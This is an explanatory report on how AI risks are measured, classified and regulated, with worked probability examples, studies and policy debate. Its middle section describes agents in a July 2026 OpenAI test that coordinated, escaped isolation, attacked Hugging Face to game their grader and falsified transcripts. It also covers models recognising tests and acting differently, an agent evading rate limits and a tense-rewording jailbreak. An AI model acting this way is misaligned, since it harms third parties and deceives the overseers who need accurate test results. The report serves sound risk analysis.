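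OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model would break into the computer infrastructure around it during a cybersecurity exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. A rate reported without accounting for the instructions and software around the model could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

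This is the easiest of the five conditions to repair, at least in principle, because a provider can repeat its tests after each change. However, deployers often add the tools, and they may lack both the tests and the skill to run them.

### What a test shows

Analysts use test results to judge whether an AI system can do something and whether it will do so in ordinary use, but most published scores are poor evidence for either.

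Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that errs at random in 3% of its tries gets four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The questions are also not a fair sample of easy questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had already got wrong. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to let a model work through a thousand routine cases without supervision.

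Rewording a question can change a model's answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports results for 20 models on several wordings of questions from *MMLU*, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The median accuracy was 70.6%, but the median model got only 46.1% of the questions right in every wording, and 87.2% right in at least one.

Which of these figures an analyst should use depends on the harm. For patients who ask about a dose once, in their own words, the relevant figure is 46%. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can keep rephrasing the request, so 87% is a better estimate for that risk. An analyst who uses 71% for both underestimates both risks.

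Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws a similar lesson from software engineering, where reliability means the probability of working without failure in future use under stated conditions. A benchmark score summarises performance on selected tasks. It counts as evidence of reliability for a group of users if the tasks match their intended use in kind and frequency, or if somebody can justify the connection. Most general-purpose systems have users too varied for a single reliability claim, so Zhao proposes that assessors make separate claims for separate groups.

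This reasoning assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Suppose that, in its clean test, the chatbot recognised nine in ten of the 10,000 conversations as tests and was on its best behaviour in all of those. Only the other 1,000 would then be evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on serious harms would rise from 3,000 a year to 30,000. If it recognised all of them, the test would provide no evidence about ordinary use. Nobody knows the true proportion, so the bound cannot be corrected.

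Test recognition is the most serious of the five problems because more testing of the same kind doesn't help. It makes a model's failures and refusals hard to interpret, but it matters less when a model succeeds. Recognising a test doesn't by itself give a model a skill, so a model that succeeds at a dangerous task without cheating has shown that it can do it.

### A world that reacts

Unlike a weather forecast, a published estimate of AI risk may change the risk itself. If a developer announces that its next model could help novices make weapons, it will probably add safeguards, and governments may restrict the materials. If these measures prevent the harm, the estimate will look wrong, although it may have been right when the developer made it.

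Publishing risk scenarios can also increase the danger. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people could learn from them. They add that an AI system working against its overseers might prefer harmful actions the overseers had not yet imagined, because nobody would be watching for them. Publishing some scenarios would then steer the system towards others. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check them.

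Banks, burglars and armies also react to what others expect of them. People still estimate risks in those fields by attaching conditions, such as "if the locks stay as they are". Analysts of AI can do the same, but they usually cannot tell afterwards whether a conditional estimate was good, because the condition rarely holds for long.

### The break-in of July 2026

One incident shows how these difficulties combine. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills using tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents gained control of some of the platform's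 servers. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable, so the details may change.

The agents were apparently trying to get a good mark. Many of them had tasks that were impossible. They already had a way to produce the expected answers, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the grading software to check how they had obtained those answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in gained them nothing.

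This type of incident was foreseen. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in an unintended way, and OpenAI's account mentions a boat-racing program from a decade ago that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Agents had also left their test environments before. Specialists in defending against AI agents told reporters that there was nothing new in it, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes how a security company, Xbow, forgot to switch on its safeguards during a laboratory test, after which its agent broke into a system and stole credentials. OpenAI had put its agents in isolated environments because it expected some of them to attempt unauthorised actions.

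Nobody seems to have foreseen that hundreds of agents with different tasks would form an organisation. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the attack lay outside its instructions, but carried on when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to join. A list of risks that included "agent cheats on a test" would have suggested isolating each agent more strongly, but it would not have led anyone to expect 700 agents to cheat together.

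Radical uncertainty is only part of the explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board, and reaching the internet without permission, more than a month earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model that nobody forgets an event once somebody has observed it, but at OpenAI the information did not reach the people who needed it.

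The incident also bears on the other conditions. The agents ran without the safeguards that surround OpenAI's public products, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what customers would see. METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified, so a system under test can tamper with the evidence about it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill and learned by accident about their willingness to use it on outsiders. On 7 July, the week the test began, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, saying that the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. The agents went on to do real damage during OpenAI's test, which partly answered that question.

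In response, OpenAI paused some training, delayed a release and extended its monitoring. Judging with hindsight, it says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. These changes have altered the chance of such an incident since July, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

### Other industries also began without data

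Defenders of risk estimation can reply that the risks of nuclear power, medicine and aviation were no better understood at first. Carpenter and colleagues themselves describe how medicine took over a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that let doctors count the harm that drugs do. Doctors had to describe toxicity before anyone could work out how often it occurred. In aviation, investigators examined crashes one by one, and their findings accumulated over decades.

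Nuclear engineers tried to anticipate accidents. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated the chance of a meltdown by tracing how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine. Reviewers later objected that it understated the uncertainty of its estimates. But it had drawn attention to small leaks and human error, and in 1979 a stuck valve and confused operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Much as with the July incident, it was useful that people had foreseen this type of accident, though not the specific event.

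Test recognition has a precedent outside AI. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. European regulators now also measure emissions on the road. Investigators could find and read Volkswagen's software because its engineers had written it. An AI model's tendency to act differently in a test emerges in training, so investigators have to infer it from the model's behaviour, or from records of its reasoning that may be incomplete.

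Aviation and medicine built up lists of possible failures and records of how often each occurs, and people could do the same for AI. The other conditions that make risks easier to characterise in those fields are harder to meet for AI. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, and its wing bends on a test rig as it does in the air. The human liver did not change over the century in which doctors studied it. AI developers replace systems within months, so records of failures will be most useful for whatever carries over from one model to the next, such as the tendency to cheat on impossible tasks.

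According to The Decoder, an AI news site, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before it examined this one. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. Such a log would have included the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May, and the staff who let the evaluation continue in late June could have looked it up.

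## How future AI risks are classified and estimated

Logs of AI incidents, such as those METR wants companies to keep, need categories, and so do lists of harms that have not happened yet. Researchers have proposed dozens of classification schemes, and the choice of scheme affects whom people hold responsible and which risks they try to estimate.

### Three ways to sort risks

The largest collection of AI risks is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By March 2026, it contained 1,725 entries extracted from existing lists in 74 documents. The same word often referred to different risks. For example, "privacy" could mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government spies on its citizens.

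The AI Risk Repository classifies risks in two ways. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurs before or after release. Each of these factors also has an "other" category for mixed or unclear cases. Its domain taxonomy groups risks by subject into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The seven domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems.

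The average list covers eight of the database's 24 risk categories. Only 7% of the lists mention risks from several AI agents interacting, the kind behind the Hugging Face break-in. These counts measure how often authors mention a risk, and a risk that twenty authors copy from one another is counted twenty times. The database doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is, so the counts don't show which risks are dangerous. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks into the same categories.

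Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Systemic risks, such as the loss of jobs or of people's ability to make their own decisions, come from widespread use of AI.

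*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorts risks by what they damage. Its five groups are misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure (such as employment and education), and catastrophic and existential risks. It leaves out military uses of AI.

### An agent that damages a bystander's system

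A hypothetical shop owner asks an AI agent to collect a wholesaler's prices every morning. The wholesaler's website limits how many requests a visitor can make. The agent gets round the limit and delivers the price list, but it sends so many requests that it crashes the wholesaler's ordering system, and the wholesaler loses a day's orders.

In the MIT causal taxonomy, someone who blames the agent's decision would code the cause as AI, while someone who blames the owner for leaving the agent unattended would code it as human. Intent is also hard to code, because the agent meant to evade the limit but not to crash anything. Whether the cause is coded as human or AI could affect regulation. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could answer risks from human decisions with training requirements and risks from AI actions with technical standards. Here, that would mean either training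 for the shop owner or a technical standard for the developer.

Under Bengio and colleagues' classification, the crash looks like a malfunction, which suggests the developer is responsible. Yet they define reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends, and for its owner the agent worked as intended. Their term "misaligned" fits better, because it includes conflict with society's intentions. If the owner had told the agent to crash the site, the same traffic would count as malicious use and the owner would be to blame. Bengio and colleagues list liability for agents as an open problem, particularly where several agents interact and nobody can tell when the failure occurred.

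Under the World Internet Conference's scheme, the classification of the crash depends on what the wholesaler sells. If it supplies medicines to hospitals, the crash is a critical system risk, and people will ask why a critical supplier's system was so easy to crash. If it sells toys, no group clearly fits. The conference cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence for catastrophic and existential risks, although those agents were also damaging an outsider's system while carrying out an assigned task. It assigns responsibility separately from the five groups, according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. This is the most sensible of the approaches for this case, because the developer would be responsible for the agent's readiness to evade limits and the owner for the permissions they gave it.

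None of these schemes classifies risks by whether the victim had anything to do with the AI system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions, one of which, "reach", separates harm to the people involved from harm to third parties. The wholesaler's loss is clearly harm to a third party. But the label is hard to apply consistently. Chin codes the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", although the victims of such an attack would mostly be bystanders.

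### Present harms against future harms

Bengio and colleagues limited their report to emerging risks and left bias, privacy and environmental damage to others. AI researchers have disagreed for years about whether to focus on future risks or present harms. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models, partly because they feared humanity could lose control of its civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the harms were already happening and resulted from decisions by the companies deploying the systems.

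People who prioritize AI's present harms can point to existing victims. Researchers can count the applicants a biased hiring system rejects, change the system and count again, but they may never learn whether money spent on preventing a hypothetical catastrophe did any good. Talk of superintelligence can also suit the companies building AI, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from choices they have already made. Present harms also appear to be growing. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD monitor that recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards reported in the media in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and even more in the first eight months of 2026. Heavier press coverage may explain some of the rise.

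Those who put future harms first reply that counting harms and correcting them works only when people can recover from them. If an engineered pathogen kills a million people, better policy the following year won't undo the deaths, and safeguards can take years to develop. Courts and newspapers already put some pressure on companies over harms that have victims, but nobody can claim compensation for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Even unlikely catastrophes are a concern, because a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a million deaths is an expected 1,000 deaths a year.

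That last argument depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which is the main point of disagreement between the two sides. If nobody can justify the figure, a large enough imagined loss will outweigh any real one. But leaving it out of a budget amounts to setting it at zero, which nobody can justify either.

Work on present AI harms and work on future ones compete less than the debate suggests, because an incident log, independent testers and liability for developers would help with both. They do compete for testers' time, since a month spent on pathogens can't be spent on hiring systems. The boundary between present and future harms also shifts. In 2025, for example, an attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company was still a future harm.

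The World Internet Conference rates each risk by its urgency and potential consequences. Fraud is urgent but each case does limited harm, so the priority is a quick response. Slow and widespread effects, such as changes in employment, need long-term monitoring. Where harm would be fast, widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test before release and keep the means to shut the system down. Other risks get routine management. The conference sets no numerical cut-offs, so a government can use the scheme to choose the kind of action for each risk but not to decide how to divide its money among them.

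### From a scenario to a number

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with estimation. Scenario building traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. A score on a test of dangerous abilities is one input to such a model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers but does not define the term.

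Estimating a risk requires choosing a scenario. According to the FBI, criminals have been using AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials since April 2025. In a hypothetical scenario, criminals try the same trick on a group of companies 50 times a year, phoning accounts clerks in the chief executive's voice to demand an urgent transfer.

An estimate can break the scenario into three steps. The clerk has to believe the caller, the transfer has to get past the company's payment check, and the money has to disappear before the bank can recall it.

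**The analyst elicits a probability for each step** from fraud investigators and bank staff. For the payment check, the analyst asks how often it fails when the clerk is already convinced that the boss is waiting, because it may fail much more often then than it does in general. Suppose the answers are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

**Combine them.** The expected number of successful frauds a year is

50 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5

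If cloned voices double the chance that a clerk believes the caller, from 0.2 to 0.4, the result doubles to 3. But if the experts' estimates for the payment check range from 0.1 to 0.5, the result ranges from 50 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 to 50 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5. Uncertainty about an ordinary office procedure can therefore change the result fivefold, more than the doubling caused by AI.

This is useful even if nobody trusts the estimate of 3. An analyst with a limited budget should study payment checks before voices. If a rule that clerks must phone the chief executive back halved the check's failure rate from 0.3 to 0.15, the total would return to 1.5, cancelling the effect of AI.

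**Revising with new evidence.** Suppose that the analyst considers 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 equally likely for the payment check, and then learns of ten cases in which the clerk believed the caller. In four of them, the transfer got past the check. For each candidate value p, the chance of that result is proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁶. The updated probabilities are about 3% for 0.1, 48% for 0.3 and 49% for 0.5. The average for this step rises from 0.3 to 0.39, which raises the expected number of frauds from 3 to 3.9.

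The number of attempts is also an estimate, and AI may affect it more than anything else. If automated calling raised attempts from 50 to 200 a year, the expected number would rise from 3 to 12 with no change in the three steps.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Multiplying three numbers works for a simple chain, but when a step can fail in several ways, engineers use fault trees. They start from the unwanted event and work backwards, joining causes with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough. In the fraud example, the money is lost only if all three steps happen, so an AND joins them. The payment check fails if the clerk skips it OR the criminals fake the confirmation message. If these are independent and have probabilities of 20% and 12.5%, the check fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.3.

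An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a phone call, and branches at each point where a safeguard works or fails. It therefore includes harmless outcomes as well as harmful ones, whereas a fault tree works backward from a particular failure. The *Reactor Safety Study* used both methods.

A simple fault tree can give the wrong estimate when one hidden cause affects several steps. Suppose the criminals' software is equally likely to be good or poor. With good software, the clerk believes the caller 60% of the time and the payment check fails 50% of the time, perhaps because the software also fakes messages well. With poor software, the figures are 20% and 10%. The averages are 40% and 30%, as before, and multiplying them gives 3 frauds a year. But good software leads to 7.5 frauds a year and poor software to 0.5, so the correct average is 4. Multiplying the averages underestimates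 the risk by a quarter and doesn't show how widely the number of frauds could vary.

A Bayesian network represents this directly, as a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Here arrows would run from "quality of software" to both "clerk believes caller" and "check fails". Evidence about one variable can change the probabilities of the others, so a report of unusually convincing voices would also raise the estimated probability that the payment check fails.

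One drawback is how quickly the tables grow. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three other yes-or-no variables needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as banks tightening their checks because of fraud and criminals changing tactics because of the checks.

### Two methods for AI, and what experts made of them

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two proposals that use these tools, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

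| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Selected scenarios, each split into steps | A map of the variables that jointly determine the threat |
| Source of the numbers | Past data for a baseline, then expert judgement of how much AI changes each part | Expert estimates of how the variables depend on one another, revised as evidence arrives |
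| Result | A range for damage per year | The probability that a threat has crossed a limit set in advance |
| Most useful for | Finding the step where a safeguard would help most | Deciding whether to trigger a pause or an audit |
| Main weakness | Scenarios nobody selected are missing from the total | The tables grow quickly, and loops need extra machinery |

In the scenario-based method, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, experts judge what AI models' scores on tests such as hacking challenges imply for each step of an attack. The analyst turns their answers into a probability distribution for each step. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range instead of a single figure.

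Leading proponents of both methods helped write the comparison, so it isn't neutral, and it doesn't name a winner. Participants largely agreed that the field will need several models, because deciding whether a limit has been crossed is a different task from choosing a safeguard. Two models may also give different damage estimates but rank the safeguards in the same order, and that shared ranking may matter more than the totals to someone choosing a safeguard.

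Participants were sceptical about adding detail to the models. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters have forty-five. Estimating all those relationships from poor data can add more uncertainty than it removes. Participants also thought many current estimates are effectively lower bounds, because each model covers only some scenarios. Such estimates can justify a safeguard, but they can't show that a system is safe.

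Experts who know both AI and a field such as virology are scarce and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to act as experts. Jackson and colleagues report promising agreement with human estimates in some tests. They also warn of circularity, because the systems giving the estimates are closely related to those being assessed.

Checking the results is the hardest problem, because the risk models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Analysts can still check parts of a model, for instance by running an experiment on a single step.

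### An experiment with biology novices

The most thorough public experiment of this kind tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work, a step in making biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions beyond the goals and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

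The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not estimate AI's effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

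Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling makes better use of sparse data, but this estimate deserves less weight than a result from the planned analysis.

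An analyst can use the trial's result in a risk model, much as the fraud example used the doubling. The trial's estimated multiplier for all three core tasks together is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% of novices who succeeded without AI, it gives about 9%, with a range from about 5% to 16%. That range would be wider if it allowed for uncertainty in the 6.6%. The estimate covers one part of the path to a weapon and leaves out obtaining dangerous material, spreading it and avoiding the police. It also doesn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists.

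The figure is also old for this field. Participants had trouble because the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and both errors could become less common as models improve. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, but it can't be relied on much for those of December 2026.

Still, it shows that written tests can be a poor guide to what people achieve with AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model released that spring, outperformed 94% of specialists on a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures. The novices had access to models of the same generation but rated YouTube as more helpful than any of them.

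### What 272 experts expected

Analysts cannot run trials of events such as a power grab or a collapse of public trust, so for most risks they have only expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected expert opinion with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The 272 experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

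Each expert judged only the risks they said they knew about, out of the 24 subdomains in the MIT database. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to democracy or rights on the scale of a civilisation. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario with no additional AI-specific safeguards, and for one in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

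| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With pragmatic safeguards, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. None fell below 5%. The five include concerns from both sides of the dispute over present and future harms, since people who focus on present harms are usually the ones who raise unemployment and environmental damage.

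The panel also considered users and the public the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. By that judgment, the wholesaler with the crashed ordering system bears little responsibility and the agent's developer a great deal. The experts agreed most at the extremes of the scale, reaching the study's standard for consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

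### What the experts' numbers can and cannot show

The study counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths, which would be far worse. The 21.5% therefore can't be read as the chance that AI kills a million people by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the severity levels may not be equivalent across those kinds.

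The intervals in the table are narrower than the spread of the experts' estimates. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't show whether the average is right, because the interval would be very narrow if every expert gave the same wrong estimate.

The probabilities also can't be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 described the same disaster, the chance would be 10%. The actual figure depends on how much the risks overlap, which the study didn't measure. The categories do overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

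The results also depend on who answered. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 took part, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were for an event that kills about 800 million people, so they can't be compared directly with the survey's figures. Saeri and colleagues describe their averages as consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard under which 20% and 2% would count as consistent.

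The study's comparisons between risks are more informative than its totals. The same group of experts used the same scale for every risk, so a tendency to exaggerate would partly cancel out when comparing weapons with fraud, for example. It wouldn't cancel out completely because each expert rated a different selection of risks. The two scenarios are harder to compare. The average probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% with pragmatic safeguards, but the study didn't define those safeguards, so each expert imagined their own.

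Nobody can score these forecasts before late 2030. The limited record on narrower questions shows errors in both directions. Experts have underestimated how quickly AI would gain abilities. Bengio and colleagues, for example, report a short-lived consensus that it could not manage multi-day projects. The biology trial suggests the opposite error, overestimating what people can do with AI, since impressive scores on paper did not lead to many more finished experiments. During the trial, participants with only the internet became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

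## When to act on uncertain risks and how much risk to accept

Governments and companies must decide whether to act on the experts' forecasts long before anyone can check them. They must also decide how much risk to accept, and it is easy to confuse the two decisions. Someone can think it is too early for strict rules on AI and still consider a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe far too high.

### Too early or too late

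In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technologies. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so many companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol followed this pattern. In 1925, after several refinery workers had died of lead poisoning, the US Surgeon General called a conference where some doctors warned that exhaust fumes would harm the public. An expert committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research, most of which the industry paid for over the following decades. When the United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, tens of millions of its cars ran on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in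 2021. Because such mistakes are hard to foresee, Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies that they can easily correct later.

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues name four sources of difficulty. First, scientific understanding has gaps. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. Second, there are information asymmetries, because developers know what went wrong during training and outsiders usually don't. Third, markets fail because companies don't pay for much of the harm their products do to third parties, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Fourth,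 institutions are slow and poorly coordinated, while AI systems cross borders and a few models support applications in many sectors.

Collingridge's dilemma is mainly about ignorance that time will reduce, but waiting does not by itself fix information asymmetries or market failures. For example, an OpenAI team knew about the agents' message board more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in, and a regulator waiting for evidence would not have heard about it.

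### The case for acting early

People who want to act before there is proof of severe harm argue that proof comes late, safeguards take time to build, and some harms are permanent.

Proof of danger comes late because a dangerous system can work well for years. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after nine successful missions. The whole shuttle fleet had flown 24. By the method used for the chatbot that passed its test, 24 safe flights are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight, so the clean record reassured engineers much more than it should have.

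People need time to design and test safeguards, and often to pass laws requiring them. If the length of the tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to models that can finish tasks about 100 times as long as models could when drafting began. Companies need time too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Dozens of engineers had already changed teams to work on this, and more than 100 other employees were moving.

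Some harms, such as deaths, are obviously permanent, while others are permanent for technical reasons. For example, a company can withdraw a closed-weight model but cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Even if all this is true, it shows only that waiting has a cost. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million a year, and lawmakers think there is a 5% chance that a hazard is real but will know for certain in a year. If the hazard is real, it will do €300 million of damage in that year. Waiting costs 5% of €300 million, or €15 million on average, so acting now is cheaper. If the chance were 3%, waiting would cost €9 million on average and would be cheaper than acting.

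Acting now is cheaper only if the lawmakers can repeal the safeguard once they know whether it is needed. If they had to keep it for ten years, acting now would cost €10 million plus a 95% chance of wasting another €90 million, for an expected cost of €95.5 million. Lawmakers have reason to act early if the harm would be permanent, but also reason to wait if they could not repeal the rule.

### What early rules can get wrong

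One objection is that early rules may target the wrong models. The American executive order on AI of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At the time, training computation was a reasonable guide to a model's capability. But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶, and many of them far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The rule would have missed most of that year's models from a leading developer.

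Early rules can also be hard to replace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how early decisions about the internet shaped it long afterwards. The report treats this as a reason to assess risks before companies have settled on a design, but it is equally a reason to worry about early mistakes by regulators.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, governments should restrict any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe. Sunstein argued that restrictions may also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026)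 give the example of self-driving cars, writing that people resist them even though they are safer than human drivers.

Sunstein still defended a narrower version of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He thought it can then make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as this does not require disastrous sacrifices. Supporters of early action on AI can accept this version, but they then have to argue that the worst outcome of slowing AI down is less bad than the worst outcome of continuing. People who expect AI to cure major diseases, or who fear that a hostile state will get ahead, may disagree.

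Other critics want more evidence. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues reply that waiting does not produce neutral evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for the companies or taken their money. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen signatories of a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had company affiliations that the article did not list. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations but did not say what they were.

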